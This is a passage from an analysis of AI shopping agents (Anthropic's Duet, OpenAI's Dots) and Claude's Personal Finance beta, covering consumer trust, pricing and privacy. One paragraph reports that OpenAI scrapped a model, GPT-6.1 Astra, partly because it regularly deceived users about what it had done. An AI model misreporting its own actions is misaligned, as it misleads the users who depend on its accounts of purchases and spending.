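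Most consumers may not be ready to let an agent buy for them anyway. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reports that most people say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. An Accenture executive, however, says the company found that almost three-quarters of consumers would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Accenture sells help with building such agents, and survey respondents can mean very different things by "trust". Muse's sales suggest that a large minority will try an agent while many others wait, which is compatible with Sataua's result.

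Duet's focus on professionals helps Anthropic in some ways. Small businesses are used to paying for software, they reorder the same supplies, and an owner who saves an hour on paperwork can easily justify $20 a month. These customers may also care more about a reliable approval process than about a free agent. But OpenAI now competes for them by selling Dots on its business plans, and Anthropic's own Team and Enterprise customers can't use Duet.

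Anthropic's best opportunity may be to win users' trust, because an agent that buys things out of its user's sight must report honestly on what it did. The day before OpenAI introduced Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI launched Dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better behaved. Anthropic would still need to show that Duet's reports are more accurate than those from Dots, and nobody has published a comparison.

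Duet can be worthwhile for Anthropic without matching Muse's numbers. If it persuades existing subscribers to stay, or to move from Pro to Max, it brings in money without adding users. Duet would need many more customers to be important to a retailer like Walmart.

### Personal Finance in Claude

In November, Anthropic released a beta of Personal Finance for its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks, and sign in to the bank themselves, so Claude never sees the password. Claude can then read balances and up to two years of transactions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). It can't move, manage or invest the money.

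In Anthropic's example, a user asks where their money went this month. Claude adds up $4,309.37 of spending, more than half of it on rent and utilities, and points out a membership about to renew. It then works out that the user will have $1,393.22 left after four payments due before payday. Claude can also look for double charges and for bills that have gradually risen over the year.

With this, Duet could check whether a $300 printer fits the budget before asking for approval, or notice that a shop had charged for the same order twice. Anthropic hasn't announced a link between the two products, and some users may not want the agent that reads their email to read their bank statements too.

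Personal Finance follows the same business model as the rest of Claude, with no adverts or sponsored recommendations, and Anthropic doesn't offer credit cards, loans or savings accounts of its own. This matters more here than in an ordinary conversation, because an advertiser could learn from two years of transactions what someone buys, where they buy it and how much they can afford. Anthropic doesn't use conversations in the Personal Finance section to train its models, but users' normal privacy settings apply to what they tell Claude about their money elsewhere.
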